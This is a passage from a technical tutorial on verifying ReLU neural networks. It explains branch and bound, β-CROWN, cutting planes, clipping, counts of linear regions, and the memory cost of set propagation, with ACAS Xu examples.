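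y ≤ (z1 + z2)/2 + 2 = x1 + 2 ≤ 3.

The true maximum is 2, and interval bounds gave 4. If the verifier had used the valid but loose bounds l = -100 and u = 100, each upper side would be a ≤ z/2 + 50, and the relaxation would only give y ≤ 101.

Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake (2017), in *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming*, measured how much this matters. They checked a handwritten-digit classifier against small changes to every pixel. With tight bounds, their solver explored an average of 1.91 nodes per image, and for most images it did not have to search. When they replaced l and u by -M and M, where M is the larger of -l and u, the average rose to 1,279 nodes. The time per image increased from 3.5 seconds to over 76 minutes. Most of those 76 minutes went into calculating the bounds.

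Calculating tight bounds takes time too, so Tjeng and colleagues start with interval arithmetic and solve linear programs only for neurons that still look unstable. Once a neuron is known to be stable, it needs no δ, and better bounds on it would not help. They compared two networks with the same architecture and 4,804 ReLUs each. On an average image, the first had 121 unstable neurons and took 3.5 seconds to verify, while the second, trained differently, had 546 and took 136 seconds.

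### Branch and bound

A mixed-integer solver's search is one example of *branch and bound*. The general procedure keeps a list of subproblems, which at first contains only the original problem, and repeats the following steps:

1. Take a subproblem from the list and compute an upper bound on how far the output can go towards the forbidden region.
2. If the bound proves that the output cannot get there, drop the subproblem.
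3. Otherwise, test a promising input in the actual network. If it violates the property, stop and return it.
4. If it does not, split the subproblem in two and put both halves on the list.

If the list is empty, the property holds. For the small network and the threshold of 2.5, the search with triangle relaxations goes as follows.

| Subproblem | Upper bound as a function of the inputs | Largest value | Next step |
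|---|---|---|---|
| Whole box | x1 + 2 | 3 | Split on z1 |
| z1 ≤ 0 | (x1 - x2)/2 + 1 | 2 | Drop |
| z1 ≥ 0 | 1.5·x1 + 0.5·x2 + 1 | 3 | Split on z2 |
| z1 ≥ 0, z2 ≥ 0 | 2·x1 | 2 | Drop |
| z1 ≥ 0, z2 ≤ 0 | x1 + x2 | 2 | Drop |

In the second row, the first ReLU outputs zero, so only the triangle of the second ReLU remains. Its bound of 2 is below 2.5, so the search drops this case without splitting on the sign of z2. In the third row, the first ReLU is exact, but the second can still contribute too much, so the search has to split again. The tree has five nodes, three of which are leaves, or subproblems that the search dropped without splitting further. Set propagation, by comparison, built four stars.

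These are *neuron splits*. A neuron split makes the relaxation exact for that neuron, so the search ends once it has split on every unstable neuron, if not sooner. An *input split* instead cuts the input box in two. This shrinks every neuron's range or leaves it unchanged, which tightens many triangles at once.

In the small network, cutting the box at x2 = 0 lowers the bound from 3 to about 2.67 on both halves. Cutting each half again, at x2 = 0.5 and x2 = -0.5, gives bounds of at most 2.4 on all four strips and proves the property. This takes seven nodes, two more than neuron splits need. The number of input splits also has no limit, because a box that contains the border between two linear regions still has an unstable neuron, however small the box is.

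Splitting the inputs is attractive when there are few of them and many neurons benefit. When Marabou divides a problem among several processors, by default it splits the inputs if there are at most ten and the ReLUs otherwise.

The choice of which neuron to split also affects the number of branches. One common rule, BaBSR, quickly estimates how much each split would improve the bound. Another, Filtered Smart Branching (FSB), takes the best few candidates from such an estimate and computes the bounds after splitting on each. *Beta-CROWN* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) compares the two rules within the same verifier. On the deepest of its three image classifiers, the average number of branches fell from about 205 with BaBSR to 41 with FSB.

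### β-CROWN: bounds without linear programs

A search may visit hundreds of thousands of nodes, and solving a linear program at each one is slow. *Bound propagation* replaces the linear program with substitution. The bound x1 + 2 in the first row of the table came from replacing a1 and a2 in y = a1 + a2 with the upper sides of their triangles, and then replacing z1 and z2 with their formulas.

In a deeper network, CROWN repeats these two steps from the output back to the input. An upper bound on y uses the upper side of the triangle where a ReLU's output has a positive coefficient, and the lower bound a ≥ αz where the coefficient is negative. Any α from 0 to 1 is valid. The result is a single linear function of the inputs. Finding its maximum over a box takes only simple arithmetic, because each input can be set to whichever end of its range makes the function larger.

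CROWN cannot make full use of splits, however. Suppose that on the branch z1 ≤ 0 of some larger network, substitution ends with

y ≤ 2·x1 + x2.

Over the whole box, this gives y ≤ 3. But the branch contains only points with x1 + x2 ≤ 0, where 2·x1 + x2 = x1 + (x1 + x2) is at most 1. A linear program would find this tighter bound because the split is one of its constraints. CROWN uses the split only to replace the ReLU with zero, then maximises over the whole box.

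β-CROWN, the method that Wang and colleagues introduced, brings the split constraint into the substitution with a *Lagrange multiplier*, a number β ≥ 0 that puts a price on violating a constraint. On this branch z1 is never positive, so subtracting β·z1 can only make the right-hand side larger, and the bound remains valid:

y ≤ 2·x1 + x2 - β(x1 + x2).

The right-hand side is linear again, and its maximum over the box depends on β:

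| β | Function of the inputs | Maximum over the box |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2·x1 + x2 | 3 |
| 0.5 | 1.5·x1 + 0.5·x2 | 2 |
| 1 | x1 | 1 |
| 3 | -x1 - 2·x2 | 3 |

The bound is as good as the linear program's when β = 1. For a branch with z1 ≥ 0, the method adds β·z1 instead.

In a deep network, every split neuron has its own β. When the substitution reaches a split neuron's layer, the program adds that neuron's β term and carries it back to the inputs. It then lowers the bound by adjusting all the β and α values together with gradient descent, the technique used to train networks. Since every β ≥ 0 gives a correct bound, the program can stop after a few steps without risking a wrong verdict. Wang and colleagues prove that, with the best α and β, the bound equals that of the linear program with the same l and u for each neuron. β-CROWN can improve on that bound by also tightening l and u during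 the same optimisation.

The multipliers also make the search complete. Some splits create branches that contain no inputs, and CROWN alone cannot detect them. In the small network with x1 between -1 and -0.5, each neuron can be active on its own, but both cannot be active at once because z1 + z2 = 2·x1 is negative. On the branch that assumes both are active, y equals 2·x1. Adding β·z1 + β·z2 gives the bound 2(1 + β)·x1, which is at most -(1 + β). This bound falls without limit as β grows, so the search can drop the branch.

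All of this consists of matrix multiplications and simple vector operations. These have the same form for every branch of a network, so a GPU can process a large batch of branches at once. The simplex method is hard to run this way because it depends on a long sequence of small decisions, each based on the one before.

On the smallest of the three image classifiers, a verifier that solved linear programs took an average of 2,368 seconds per property and visited about 1,000 branches. β-CROWN with the same branching rule took 226 seconds and visited about 510,000. The comparison is not quite fair, since the older results came from different hardware and both averages include runs that hit the one-hour limit, but these problems can hardly explain a 500-fold difference in branches. Searching many more branches can be faster if each one takes little enough time.

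### Cutting planes

A *cutting plane* is an extra linear inequality that excludes points of the relaxation but no point that matters for the verdict. In the small network, a1 = ReLU(x1 + x2) can never exceed 1 + x2. If the neuron is active, this follows from x1 ≤ 1, and if it is inactive, from x2 ≥ -1. The same reasoning gives a2 ≤ 1 - x2. Adding the two inequalities yields

y ≤ (1 + x2) + (1 - x2) = 2,

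which proves the property at the first node without any splits.

The triangle relaxation misses this because it considers only the sum z1 = x1 + x2, not x1 and x2 separately. *Strong mixed-integer programming formulations for trained neural networks* (Anderson, Huchette and colleagues, 2018) derives encodings that are strictly stronger than earlier ones and solves image verification problems considerably faster with them. *Neural Network Verification using Partial Multi-Neuron Relaxation* (Shmuel and Katz, 2026) uses inequalities that link several neurons. Because these inequalities take time to compute, the method adds them only for a few neurons that look important. With this addition, Marabou solved 49% more queries in the paper's tests.

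*General Cutting Planes for Bound-Propagation-Based Neural Network Verification* (2022) made it possible to use cuts in bound propagation. Its method, GCP-CROWN, takes cuts from a mixed-integer solver. It gives each cut its own multiplier, as β-CROWN does for each split.

A learned clause can serve as a cut too. Davis and Wu describe how a method called BICCOS turns a refuted branch into an inequality on the δ variables. If the branch with neuron 1 active and neuron 5 inactive contains no counterexample, the cut is

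δ1 - δ5 ≤ 0.

It excludes δ1 = 1 with δ5 = 0 and allows the other three combinations, like the clause in the NeuralSAT example. Unlike the clause, it also applies to values of δ between 0 and 1, so it can improve bounds in branches where the search has not yet split on either neuron.

### Clip-and-Verify

At each node, bound propagation produces a linear function of the inputs. Older verifiers kept only the function's maximum, but *Clip-and-Verify* (Zhou, Chavez and colleagues, 2025) uses the function itself to discard part of the input box.

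The first node of the small example gave y ≤ x1 + 2. An input with y ≥ 2.5 must therefore have x1 ≥ 0.5, so the verifier can clip away three quarters of the box. On the remaining quarter, z1 and z2 both range from -0.5 to 2 instead of -2 to 2. The upper side of each triangle is now a ≤ 0.8z + 0.4, and the new bound is

y ≤ 1.6·x1 + 0.8 ≤ 2.4.

This is below 2.5, so the property holds, again without a split.

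Zhou and colleagues call this *relaxed clipping*, because it always replaces the remaining region with a box that encloses it. Each constraint needs only a short formula per input. The verifier then re-evaluates its stored linear bounds for all neurons on the smaller box. In one of their examples, this took 0.3 seconds, compared with 10 seconds for propagating bounds from scratch. Neuron splits also supply constraints, because assuming that a neuron is active or inactive restricts the inputs.

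*Complete clipping* tightens the bounds of individual neurons over exactly the part of the box that satisfies the constraints, without rounding that part up to a box. For a single constraint, this means finding the best value of one multiplier, which the program can do exactly by sorting a list of candidates. For several constraints, it adjusts one multiplier at a time. On a GPU, this was more than 880 times faster than calling Gurobi with a strict limit on the number of steps.

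Both forms reduced the size of the search on the ACAS Xu benchmark. The starting point was α,β-CROWN, a verifier built around β-CROWN.

| Method | Subproblems | Total time |
|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN without clipping | 7.15 million | 281 seconds |
| With relaxed clipping | 3.12 million | 151 seconds |
| With complete clipping | 1.53 million | 169 seconds |

Complete clipping halved the number of subproblems again but took slightly longer overall, because it does more work at each node. On a benchmark of networks for computer systems, it took almost twice as long as running without clipping. However, it was the only method to finish within three days on the hardest control problem Zhou and colleagues tried.

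α,β-CROWN combines several of these techniques. It added clipping in 2025, according to Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025) in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*. By the following year's competition, its methods included β-CROWN, GCP-CROWN and BICCOS, along with mixed-integer programming for smaller networks, according to Ladner and colleagues.

### The search depends on the property

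Set propagation needed the same four stars for thresholds of 1.5, 2.5 and 3.5. Branch and bound does a different amount of work for each threshold, even without cuts or clipping.

The first bound on y is 3, so y cannot reach 3.5 or any other threshold above 3, and the tree has a single node. For thresholds above 2 and up to 3, the search needs the five nodes in the table. For a threshold of 1.5, the first bound is too high to rule out a counterexample, but the relaxation reaches its maximum of 3 wherever x1 = 1. Testing one of those points, such as (1, 0), gives an output of 2. This exceeds 1.5, so the point is a counterexample and the search ends at the first node.

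In larger networks, a property that holds by a wide margin needs few splits. As the threshold approaches the true maximum, the relaxation has to be more accurate before the search can drop a branch. In the worst case, the search has to split on every unstable neuron on every branch. The leaves then correspond to the pieces that set propagation would have built, and the search also has to bound every node above them. In the small network, the search would bound seven nodes to cover four pieces.

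In the Reluplex experiments on ACAS Xu, the number of splits varied widely between properties. Reluplex needed an average of 570 splits per network to prove property 4 and 1,240 to prove property 3. For property 1, the average was about 37,000 on the 41 networks where it finished, and it ran out of time on the other four. Property 1 needed more splits partly because it covers a much larger set of inputs. But Reluplex found violations of property 2, which applies under similar conditions, after an average of about 8,100 splits.

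Yet property 1 holds by a wide margin. Such a margin saves splits only if the verifier's bounds are tight enough to detect it.

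## How many pieces are there, and must they all be stored?

Set propagation builds every linear piece of the network on the input set, whatever the property, so its running time depends directly on the number of pieces. Its memory use also depends on the order in which it builds them.

### One layer of neurons

If k neurons are unstable on the input set, there are at most 2^k pieces. There are usually far fewer, because most of the activation patterns don't occur for any input in the set.

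For a network with one hidden layer, geometry gives a tighter limit on the number of pieces. The inputs at which a neuron switches between active and inactive form a hyperplane, which is a point if the network has one input, a line if it has two and a plane if it has three. These hyperplanes cut the input space into the network's linear regions.

Suppose there are two inputs and N - 1 lines already divide the input plane into pieces. A new line crosses each existing line at most once, so the crossings divide it into at most N segments. Each segment cuts one existing piece in two, so the new line adds at most N pieces. One line therefore makes 2 pieces, two lines make up to 4, three make up to 7 and four make up to 11.

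The same argument works with n inputs. Let R(N, n) be the largest number of pieces that N hyperplanes can make in n dimensions. Then

R(N, n) = R(N-1, n) + R(N-1, n-1).

The last term counts the parts into which the older hyperplanes cut the new one, which itself has n - 1 dimensions. Solving this gives

R(N, n) = C(N, 0) + C(N, 1) + ... + C(N, n),

where C(N, i) is the number of ways to choose i hyperplanes out of N. For 50 neurons and five inputs, the size of the first layer in an ACAS Xu network, the sum is

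1 + 50 + 1,225 + 19,600 + 230,300 + 2,118,760 = 2,369,936.

The limit of 2^50 is about 10^15, nearly 500 million times as large. The number of inputs makes most of the difference:

| Inputs | Most pieces that 50 neurons in one layer can make |
|---|---|
| 1 | 51 |
| 2 | 1,276 |
| 3 | 20,876 |
| 5 | 2,369,936 |
| 10 | about 13 billion |
| 50 or more | 2^50, about 10^15 |

With a fixed number of inputs n, the number of sets grows only about as fast as N^n, which is why enumeration is feasible at all for networks like those of ACAS Xu. Liu and colleagues write that the number grows exponentially with the number of neurons in each layer. This is true when the network has at least as many inputs as neurons, since the sum then equals 2^N.

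A verifier can need far fewer pieces than the formula gives, because the formula covers the whole input space and the verifier only needs the pieces inside the input set. *Traversing the Local Polytopes of ReLU Neural Networks* (Xu, Vaughan and colleagues, 2021) gives an example with two inputs and 20 neurons. This network has about a million possible activation patterns, but the formula gives a maximum of 211 pieces. The square from -1 to 1 contains 91 pieces, and a smaller box inside it contains only 8.

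### What further layers add

A neuron in the second layer receives piecewise linear inputs, so the boundary between its active and inactive sides bends wherever it crosses the boundary of a first-layer neuron. *Characterizing the Discrete Geometry of ReLU Networks* (Gaines and Bi, 2026) illustrates this with a two-input network in which three first-layer neurons cut the plane into 7 regions. The boundary of a single second-layer neuron forms a closed ring through 6 of them, splitting each in two for a total of 13 regions, whereas a fourth straight line could have produced at most 11.

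The one-layer formula gives a crude upper limit for a deep network. Within each region of the first layer, the inputs to the second layer are affine functions of the network's inputs, so the second layer can cut that region into at most 2,369,936 pieces. The third layer can do the same to each of those pieces, and so on. For the six layers of an ACAS Xu network, this gives 2,369,936^6, or about 10^38. That is far below 2^300 (about 10^90), but still too many pieces for any program to enumerate.

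Measured counts are much smaller. Gaines and Bi trained small networks on artificial clustering problems and counted every region in the input space. They averaged the counts over five training runs for each architecture.

| Hidden layers of 16 neurons | Regions, four inputs | Regions, five inputs | Activation patterns |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2,517 | 6,885 | 65,536 |
| 2 | 42,243 | 269,000 | 4.3 billion |
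| 3 | 223,000 | 1.78 million | 2.8 × 10^14 |
| 4 | 624,000 | 5.03 million | 1.8 × 10^19 |

The first row matches the formula, apart from rounding. The measured average for five inputs was 6,884.87, probably because the search sometimes missed a tiny region. With five inputs, the second layer multiplies the count by 39, the third by about 7 and the fourth by about 3. One likely reason growth slows is that the regions get smaller with each layer, so a new boundary misses most of them.

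### Counts on ACAS Xu

In *Reachability Analysis for Feed-Forward Neural Networks using Face Lattices*, Yang, Tran and colleagues (2020) computed the exact output sets of all 45 ACAS Xu networks on the input sets of properties 1 to 4 (properties 1 and 2 share an input set).

| Input set | Fewest pieces | Most pieces |
|---|---|---|
| Properties 1 and 2 | 39,810 | 1,295,596 |
| Property 3 | 88 | 70,631 |
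| Property 4 | 157 | 19,143 |

Even the largest of these numbers is below the limit for a single layer. The input sets are boxes that cover only part of the input space, so some neurons are stable from the start, and others become stable after earlier splits have narrowed a star.

The location of the input box also affects the number of pieces. Of the 45 networks, the first has the fewest pieces on property 1 and the most on properties 3 and 4. So a verifier cannot reliably predict the count from the architecture and the size of the input set, and has to start enumerating to find it.

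The counts seem reliable. NNV finished property 1 on 14 of the networks within five hours, and its piece count for each network matched exactly. For one network on property 2, Bak and colleagues report 484,555 paths, while Yang and colleagues found 484,417. The small difference probably comes from rounding, which can make a very thin piece appear or disappear.

Property 7 is much harder because its input set is its network's whole input space. Bak and colleagues' program explored hundreds of millions of paths before finding a violation.

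### The dimension of the input set

The n in the formula is the number of columns in V, which is the number of directions in which the input can vary. It is not necessarily the number of network inputs, because a star describes its points by coefficients α, and each neuron's boundary is a hyperplane in the space of these coefficients.

Suppose a network classifies 784-pixel images, and a property allows a given image to change only in brightness, with the same amount added to every pixel. The input set is then a line segment. One layer of 50 neurons can cut it into at most 51 pieces, as if the network had a single input. If five pixels can change independently, the limit is 2,369,936, the same as for ACAS Xu. If all 784 pixels can change independently, the formula gives 2^50 and no longer helps. *Verification of Deep Convolutional Neural Networks Using ImageStars* accordingly puts the worst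 case for one ReLU layer at about 2^N stars, where N is the number of pixels in the image entering that layer.

When every pixel can change, only stability can keep the number of pieces low. Xu and colleagues tested a small handwritten-digit classifier, with 784 inputs and hidden layers of 40 and 20 neurons, allowing each pixel to change by up to 0.01 or 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1. Their program first solves linear programs to find which hyperplanes cut through the input set, and ignores the rest. If only k hyperplanes cut through it, the limit on the number of pieces for the layer falls from 2^N to 2^k. The number of regions varied widely from image to image. With changes of up to 0.05, the program sometimes found a counterexample in the first region, but for some other images it visited more than 10,000 regions first.

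Bak and colleagues also ran their program on image networks with hundreds of inputs and thousands of neurons. It succeeded when the perturbation was small enough, but they concluded that enumeration is the wrong approach for such networks because the number of paths soon becomes too large.

Even a moderate number of inputs can make it impractical to enumerate every region. Gaines and Bi tried to do so for two networks with 128 neurons each, and gave up on both after 8 million regions. One network predicted house prices from eight inputs, and the other was the last part of an image classifier and had ten inputs. Each has fewer than half as many neurons as an ACAS Xu network. However, a search restricted to a small box of inputs would have found fewer regions.

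### Very wide networks

Few inputs do not help if a layer is wide enough. With two inputs, N neurons in one layer can make about N²/2 pieces, so doubling the width roughly quadruples the limit. Yang and colleagues tested three networks of this kind:

| Neurons in the hidden layer | Pieces found | Limit from the formula |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 4,339 | 125,251 |
| 500 | 16,760 | 125,251 |
| 1,000 | 192,709 | 500,501 |

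These counts are somewhat inflated because Yang and colleagues first cut the input set into 1,024 parts so that several processors could work at once, and a region that crosses a border is counted once in each part. Even so, the widest network had over ten times as many pieces as either of the others, and NNV did not finish it within ten hours.

The work grows even faster than the number of pieces, because the method has to process each star at every neuron. Without shortcuts, this takes up to two linear programs per star at each neuron. The total for one layer of N neurons can therefore grow as fast as N^(n+1) with n inputs, or N³ with two. Stars that have gone through more splits also have more constraints, which makes each linear program slower to solve.

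The number of neurons in a deep network is a poor guide to its number of pieces. Yang and colleagues also tested four networks with three inputs, and they obtained these networks from a controller and a model of the system it controls. Two, with 1,427 and 2,292 neurons, each had 25,312 pieces. A third, with 3,057 neurons, had 462,833, and the largest, with 3,822 neurons, had about half as many.

The same problem arises when a verifier compares two networks, for example to check that a compressed network behaves like the original. In *Geometric Path Enumeration for Equivalence Verification of Neural Networks*, Teuber, Kleine Büning and colleagues (2021) send a star through the first network, then use the constraints it collects to restrict the star that enters the second. Both networks therefore split the same input set. With five inputs and one layer of 50 neurons in each network, the maximum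 number of pieces rises from about 2.4 million for one network to about 79 million for the pair.

If the second network is a rounded copy of the first, many of its hyperplanes almost coincide with those of the original. The gaps between them form very thin pieces, which add computation and can cause errors in linear programming solvers. Teuber and colleagues therefore have an exact solver confirm that a piece is empty before they discard it. They regard the number of splits and the time spent solving linear programs as the two main bottlenecks, although the number of splits usually stays far below the worst case.

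### How much memory the stars need

The algorithm for set propagation given earlier takes all stars through one neuron before it moves on to the next. By the last layer, it is holding every piece at once. A star in the last hidden layer of an ACAS Xu network consists of

- 50 numbers for the centre c,
- 250 numbers for the basis V, which has 50 rows and 5 columns,
- up to 300 constraints from splits, with six numbers each (five coefficients and a right-hand side), or 1,800 numbers.

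At eight bytes per number, each star takes about 17 kB, so a million stars take about 17 GB. The ten constraints of the input box add less than 0.5 kB per star.

This estimate is high, because a neuron adds a constraint only if it splits the star. The number of pieces gives a low estimate. Each split turns one star into two, so the average star among 1.3 million must have gone through at least 20 splits. With 20 constraints from splits and ten from the box, a star takes about 4 kB. The network with 1,295,596 pieces therefore needs between 5 and 22 GB. This would fit on Bak and colleagues' 32 GB laptop, but property 7 would need hundreds of gigabytes even by the low estimate.

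With images, there are more stars and each one is much larger. If all 784 pixels can change and a layer has 1,000 neurons, V alone contains 784,000 numbers and takes about 6 MB.

Running several processes in parallel can multiply memory use. Yang and colleagues first distributed the sets among parallel processes at every layer. Python copied the parent process's memory to each process every time, which became very slow when there were many sets. Their second version computes the first few layers in one process and distributes the sets only once, while there are still few of them. Each process then propagates its sets through the remaining layers to the output.

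A program could also store less per star. Gaines and Bi proved that, for almost all choices of weights, the regions of a fully connected ReLU network have on average at most 2n sides, where n is the number of inputs. With five inputs, that is at most ten sides on average, whatever the depth and width. The theorem is about the whole input space, and the walls of an input box can add some sides, but most of the constraints in a star with 300 of them are probably redundant. Keeping only ten would reduce the star from 17 kB to about 3 kB. However, finding the redundant constraints normally requires solving a linear program for each constraint, which would increase the running time.

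The shortest description of a piece is its activation pattern, which takes 300 bits, or 38 bytes, for an ACAS Xu network. The program can recompute everything else from the pattern and the weights. Xu and colleagues store pieces this way. Their method starts in one piece and moves to its neighbours by flipping one neuron at a time, using a linear program to check that each new piece is not empty. It can reach the same piece by several routes, so it has to store every pattern it has checked. In the worst case, the number of these patterns is exponential in the number of neurons that cut through the input set.

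Set propagation does not need such a record. The two halves of a split share only their border, so the program never builds the same piece twice. It can also delete each star right after checking it against the forbidden region. If it processes the stars in the right order, it never has to hold many at once.

### Following one star at a time

Bak and colleagues keep a waiting list of unfinished stars and record for each one how far it has come, by layer and neuron. If the program always continues with the star that has made the least progress, all stars move through the network together. This is *breadth-first* search. If it always continues with the star that has made the most progress, it takes one star to the output before it returns to the others. This is *depth-first* search, and a stack is enough to implement it:

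```
stack = [ (input star, start of the network) ]

while the stack is not empty:
    take the newest entry off the stack: star S at position p

    while p is not the end of the network:
        if p is an affine layer:
            apply its weights and biases to S
        else if p is a ReLU neuron that is unstable on S:
            put the inactive half of S on the stack,
                with this neuron's entry of c and row of V set to zero,
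                and with the position after p
            S = the active half of S
        else if p is a ReLU neuron that is inactive on S:
            set this neuron's entry of c and row of V to zero
        p = the next position

    for each piece of the forbidden region:
        if S contains a point of this piece:        # linear program
            return "violated", with the α of that point

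return "holds"
```

Each time a star splits on the way to the output, the program continues with one half and puts the other on the stack. If k neurons are unstable on the input set, a star can split at most k times, so at any time the program holds at most k + 1 stars, counting the current one and the k postponed halves. For an ACAS Xu network, this is at most 301 stars, or about 5 MB, even if the network has hundreds of millions of pieces.

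In the two-input network, y = ReLU(z1) + ReLU(z2), both neurons are unstable, so the limit is three stars. The run looks like this:

| Star that reaches the output | Stars still waiting at that point | Stars in memory |
|---|---|---|
| z1 ≥ 0, z2 ≥ 0 | z1 ≤ 0; and z1 ≥ 0 with z2 ≤ 0 | 3 |
| z1 ≥ 0, z2 ≤ 0 | z1 ≤ 0 | 2 |
| z1 ≤ 0, z2 ≥ 0 | z1 ≤ 0 with z2 ≤ 0 | 2 |
| z1 ≤ 0, z2 ≤ 0 | none | 1 |

The breadth-first program holds all four stars at the end. The difference between three and four is small, but with 20 neurons that each split every star, the counts would be 21 and 1,048,576.

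Depth-first order can save time only when the property is violated. The depth-first program can then stop at the first star that reaches the forbidden region, while the breadth-first program has to take every star through all the layers before it can check any output. When the property holds, both programs build the same pieces and solve the same linear programs in a different order, and Bak and colleagues measured similar times for the two on such instances. Within ten minutes per instance, depth-first order solved about 120 of the 180 ACAS Xu instances and breadth-first order about 90. All the additional instances were violations of property 2.

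How early the search finds a violation depends on the property and on luck. Xu and colleagues found the violations of properties 3 and 4 in the first region they visited. For most violations of property 2, they needed about 10,000 regions, still a small part of the total. If outputs of 1.5 or more are forbidden in the small network, the program above finds a violation in its first star. If it followed the inactive halves first, it would start with the star whose output is always 0 and find the violation in the second.

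The disadvantage of depth-first order is that the output set is gone at the end of the run. To check another property on the same inputs, the program has to start again, unless it has written each star to disk before deleting it. The stars still take up to 17 GB per million, but disk space costs less than memory and the program can write them one after another. Some questions need only a short summary, such as the range of each output, for which the program just keeps the smallest and largest values so far. For an ACAS Xu network, that is ten numbers.

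Depth-first search can be split among several processors, because the postponed stars are independent of each other and any processor can take one over. In Bak and colleagues' program, each thread has its own list and works through it depth-first. From time to time, the threads publish how many stars they have left. If one has run out, the others move some of theirs to a shared queue for it to take. This is more flexible than dividing the input set in advance, because nobody knows beforehand which part contains the most pieces.

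On a server with 48 cores, the program enumerated the 484,555 paths mentioned above in about 15 seconds, compared with 655 seconds for one thread on a laptop with slower cores. About 90% of the work still went into propagating stars rather than coordinating the threads. If each thread holds at most a few hundred stars, the 48 threads together need a few hundred megabytes.

### Open subproblems in branch and bound

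Branch and bound also has a storage problem, because it has to keep every *open* subproblem, meaning one it has created but not yet settled.

A list of splits is enough to describe a subproblem, but verifiers usually also store the neurons' bounds l and u because recomputing them takes time. For an ACAS Xu network, the bounds are 600 numbers, or 2.4 kB in the four-byte format common on GPUs, so an open subproblem can take even less memory than a star. For an image classifier with 4,804 ReLUs, like the two that Tjeng and colleagues compared, the bounds take about 38 kB. Unlike the basis of a star, they do not take more memory as the number of pixels that can change grows.

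The number of open subproblems depends on the search order, as it does for stars. A verifier that splits only on neurons and searches depth-first, as SMT solvers like Reluplex do, has at most k + 1 open subproblems. Input splitting has no such limit.

General-purpose mixed-integer solvers often use *best-first* order for at least part of the search. They continue with the subproblem with the most promising bound, wherever it is in the tree. In ordinary optimisation, this can avoid a lot of work, because a good solution found early rules out many subproblems that the solver would otherwise have split.

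Search order matters less in verification, because the threshold is fixed from the start. In the small network with a threshold of 2.5, the verifier has to split any subproblem whose bound is 2.5 or more, whatever it finds elsewhere. If the property holds, it visits the same five nodes in any order. This assumes that the verifier chooses its splits the same way each time and does not transfer clauses or cuts between branches. If the property is violated, best-first order can help by first searching the part of the input set where the bounds leave the most room for a violation. Depth-first order reaches narrow subproblems sooner, but it can spend a long time in a branch that contains no violation.

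Best-first order can use a lot of memory because it moves around the tree and can leave open subproblems throughout it. In a tree where every split produces two subproblems, up to about half of all the nodes can be open at once. β-CROWN visited an average of about 510,000 branches on the smallest image classifier in its tests. In a search of that size, up to 255,000 subproblems could be open at once, and at 38 kB each they would take about 10 GB. Gurobi, for example, can limit memory use by writing open subproblems to disk when they exceed a set amount of memory.

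Using a GPU also makes the list longer. A GPU is efficient only when it bounds many subproblems at once, so the verifier cannot follow a single branch. If it takes the deepest few thousand subproblems in each round, the list can grow to roughly the batch size times the depth of the tree. This is much longer than the list in depth-first search on one processor, but it avoids the exponential growth of breadth-first search. The verifier can keep most of the list in main memory and copy only the current batch to the GPU, though the copying takes some time.

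Documented memory failures are harder to interpret than these estimates. Bak and colleagues mention an earlier comparison in which every tool failed on property 2 for the network with 484,555 paths, either running for more than 55 minutes or running out of memory. Memory can therefore be an obstacle on a network with only 300 neurons, but this doesn't establish which tools ran out of it or whether open subproblems were the cause.

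## What does each route return beyond a verdict?

Suppose the property for the two-input network forbids outputs of 1.5 or more. Both routes report that the property is violated. A solver returns the first violating input it finds, such as (1, 0), and stops. Set propagation can return every violating input, because each of its four stars pairs a part of the input square with the formula for y on that part. Adding the inequality y ≥ 1.5 to each star leaves three polygons of violating inputs.

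| Formula for y on the star | Corners of the violating polygon | Area |
|---|---|---|
| 2·x1 | (0.75, 0.75), (1, 1), (1, -1), (0.75, -0.75) | 0.4375 |
| x1 + x2 | (0.5, 1), (1, 1), (0.75, 0.75) | 0.0625 |
| x1 - x2 | (0.5, -1), (1, -1), (0.75, -0.75) | 0.0625 |
| 0 | none | 0 |

The input square has area 4, so the network violates the property on 14.1% of it. The point (1, 0) alone doesn't determine this percentage, because a solver could return the same point whether the violations covered most of the square or only a tiny corner of it.

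### Several properties from one run

Properties 1 and 2 of ACAS Xu cover the same inputs and differ only in which outputs they forbid. Yang and colleagues therefore computed the output sets once, for property 1, and reused them for property 2. Across the 45 networks, property 1 took 31,312 seconds in total and property 2 took 255.

The program can also reuse stored stars for any subset of the original input set. It adds the subset's inequalities to each star and discards the stars that become empty. Yang and colleagues suggest dividing a wide range of inputs into parts, storing the output sets for each part, and looking them up for each new question.

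### Every violating input

Property 2 says that when the intruder is distant and much slower, "clear of conflict" must not have the highest of the five scores, which would make it the worst option. The second of the 45 networks is among those that violate it. Yang and colleagues found that this network's violating inputs form a union of 104 polytopes, which they computed by rewriting the condition on the outputs as a condition on the inputs of each piece, as in the table above. All other inputs in the box satisfy the property.

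*The #DNN-Verification Problem* (Marzari, Corsi and colleagues, 2023) lists several uses for this kind of information. One is a shield, a component that blocks unsafe actions while the system is running. With 104 polytopes, a shield would only have to test the current input against a short list of inequalities for each. Another use is choosing between networks that violate the same property. A verdict cannot rank them, but one may fail on far more inputs than another.

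A program calculates the share of violating inputs by adding up the volumes of the polytopes. Computing these volumes exactly is feasible with five inputs but becomes very hard with many. The share equals the probability of a violation only if all inputs in the box are equally likely, which is hardly true of encounters between aircraft.

### Repairing a network

*Neural Network Repair with Reachability Analysis* (Yang, Yamaguchi and colleagues, 2021) describes a program that uses violating regions to repair networks. In each round, the program computes all of a network's violating input regions, adds representative inputs from them to the training data, and trains the network further. It stops when the network satisfies all the properties and still performs well enough. In tests on networks for aircraft collision avoidance and a rocket lander trained by reinforcement learning, the program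 repaired every network with negligible loss of performance.

A solver can also support repair, but a single query returns only one counterexample. Yang and colleagues describe an earlier solver-based method that corrects one counterexample per round, although a network can have several unsafe regions with infinitely many violating inputs.

Repair needs only the unsafe regions, so the program doesn't have to compute exact outputs for the rest of the input set. Yang and colleagues use over-approximations to filter out sets that cannot reach the forbidden outputs, then compute exact outputs only for those that remain. This made the analysis about five times faster and halved its memory use. But the program can't reuse its sets in the next round, because training changes the weights.

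### Feeding the outputs into the next control step

A neural network controller repeatedly reads the state of a system, such as a car's position and speed, and chooses an action that changes that state. To check whether the system stays safe for 20 steps, a verifier needs to know which states are possible after each one. Set propagation provides this set of states, which becomes the input set for the next step.

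The stars remain exact if the next state is an affine function of the current state and the controller's output. The program keeps both in the same star to preserve the relation between them, then computes the next state with one more affine map.

The number of pieces can grow exponentially with the number of steps. Take a system with a single state s between 0 and 1, whose next value is

2·ReLU(s) - 4·ReLU(s - 0.5).

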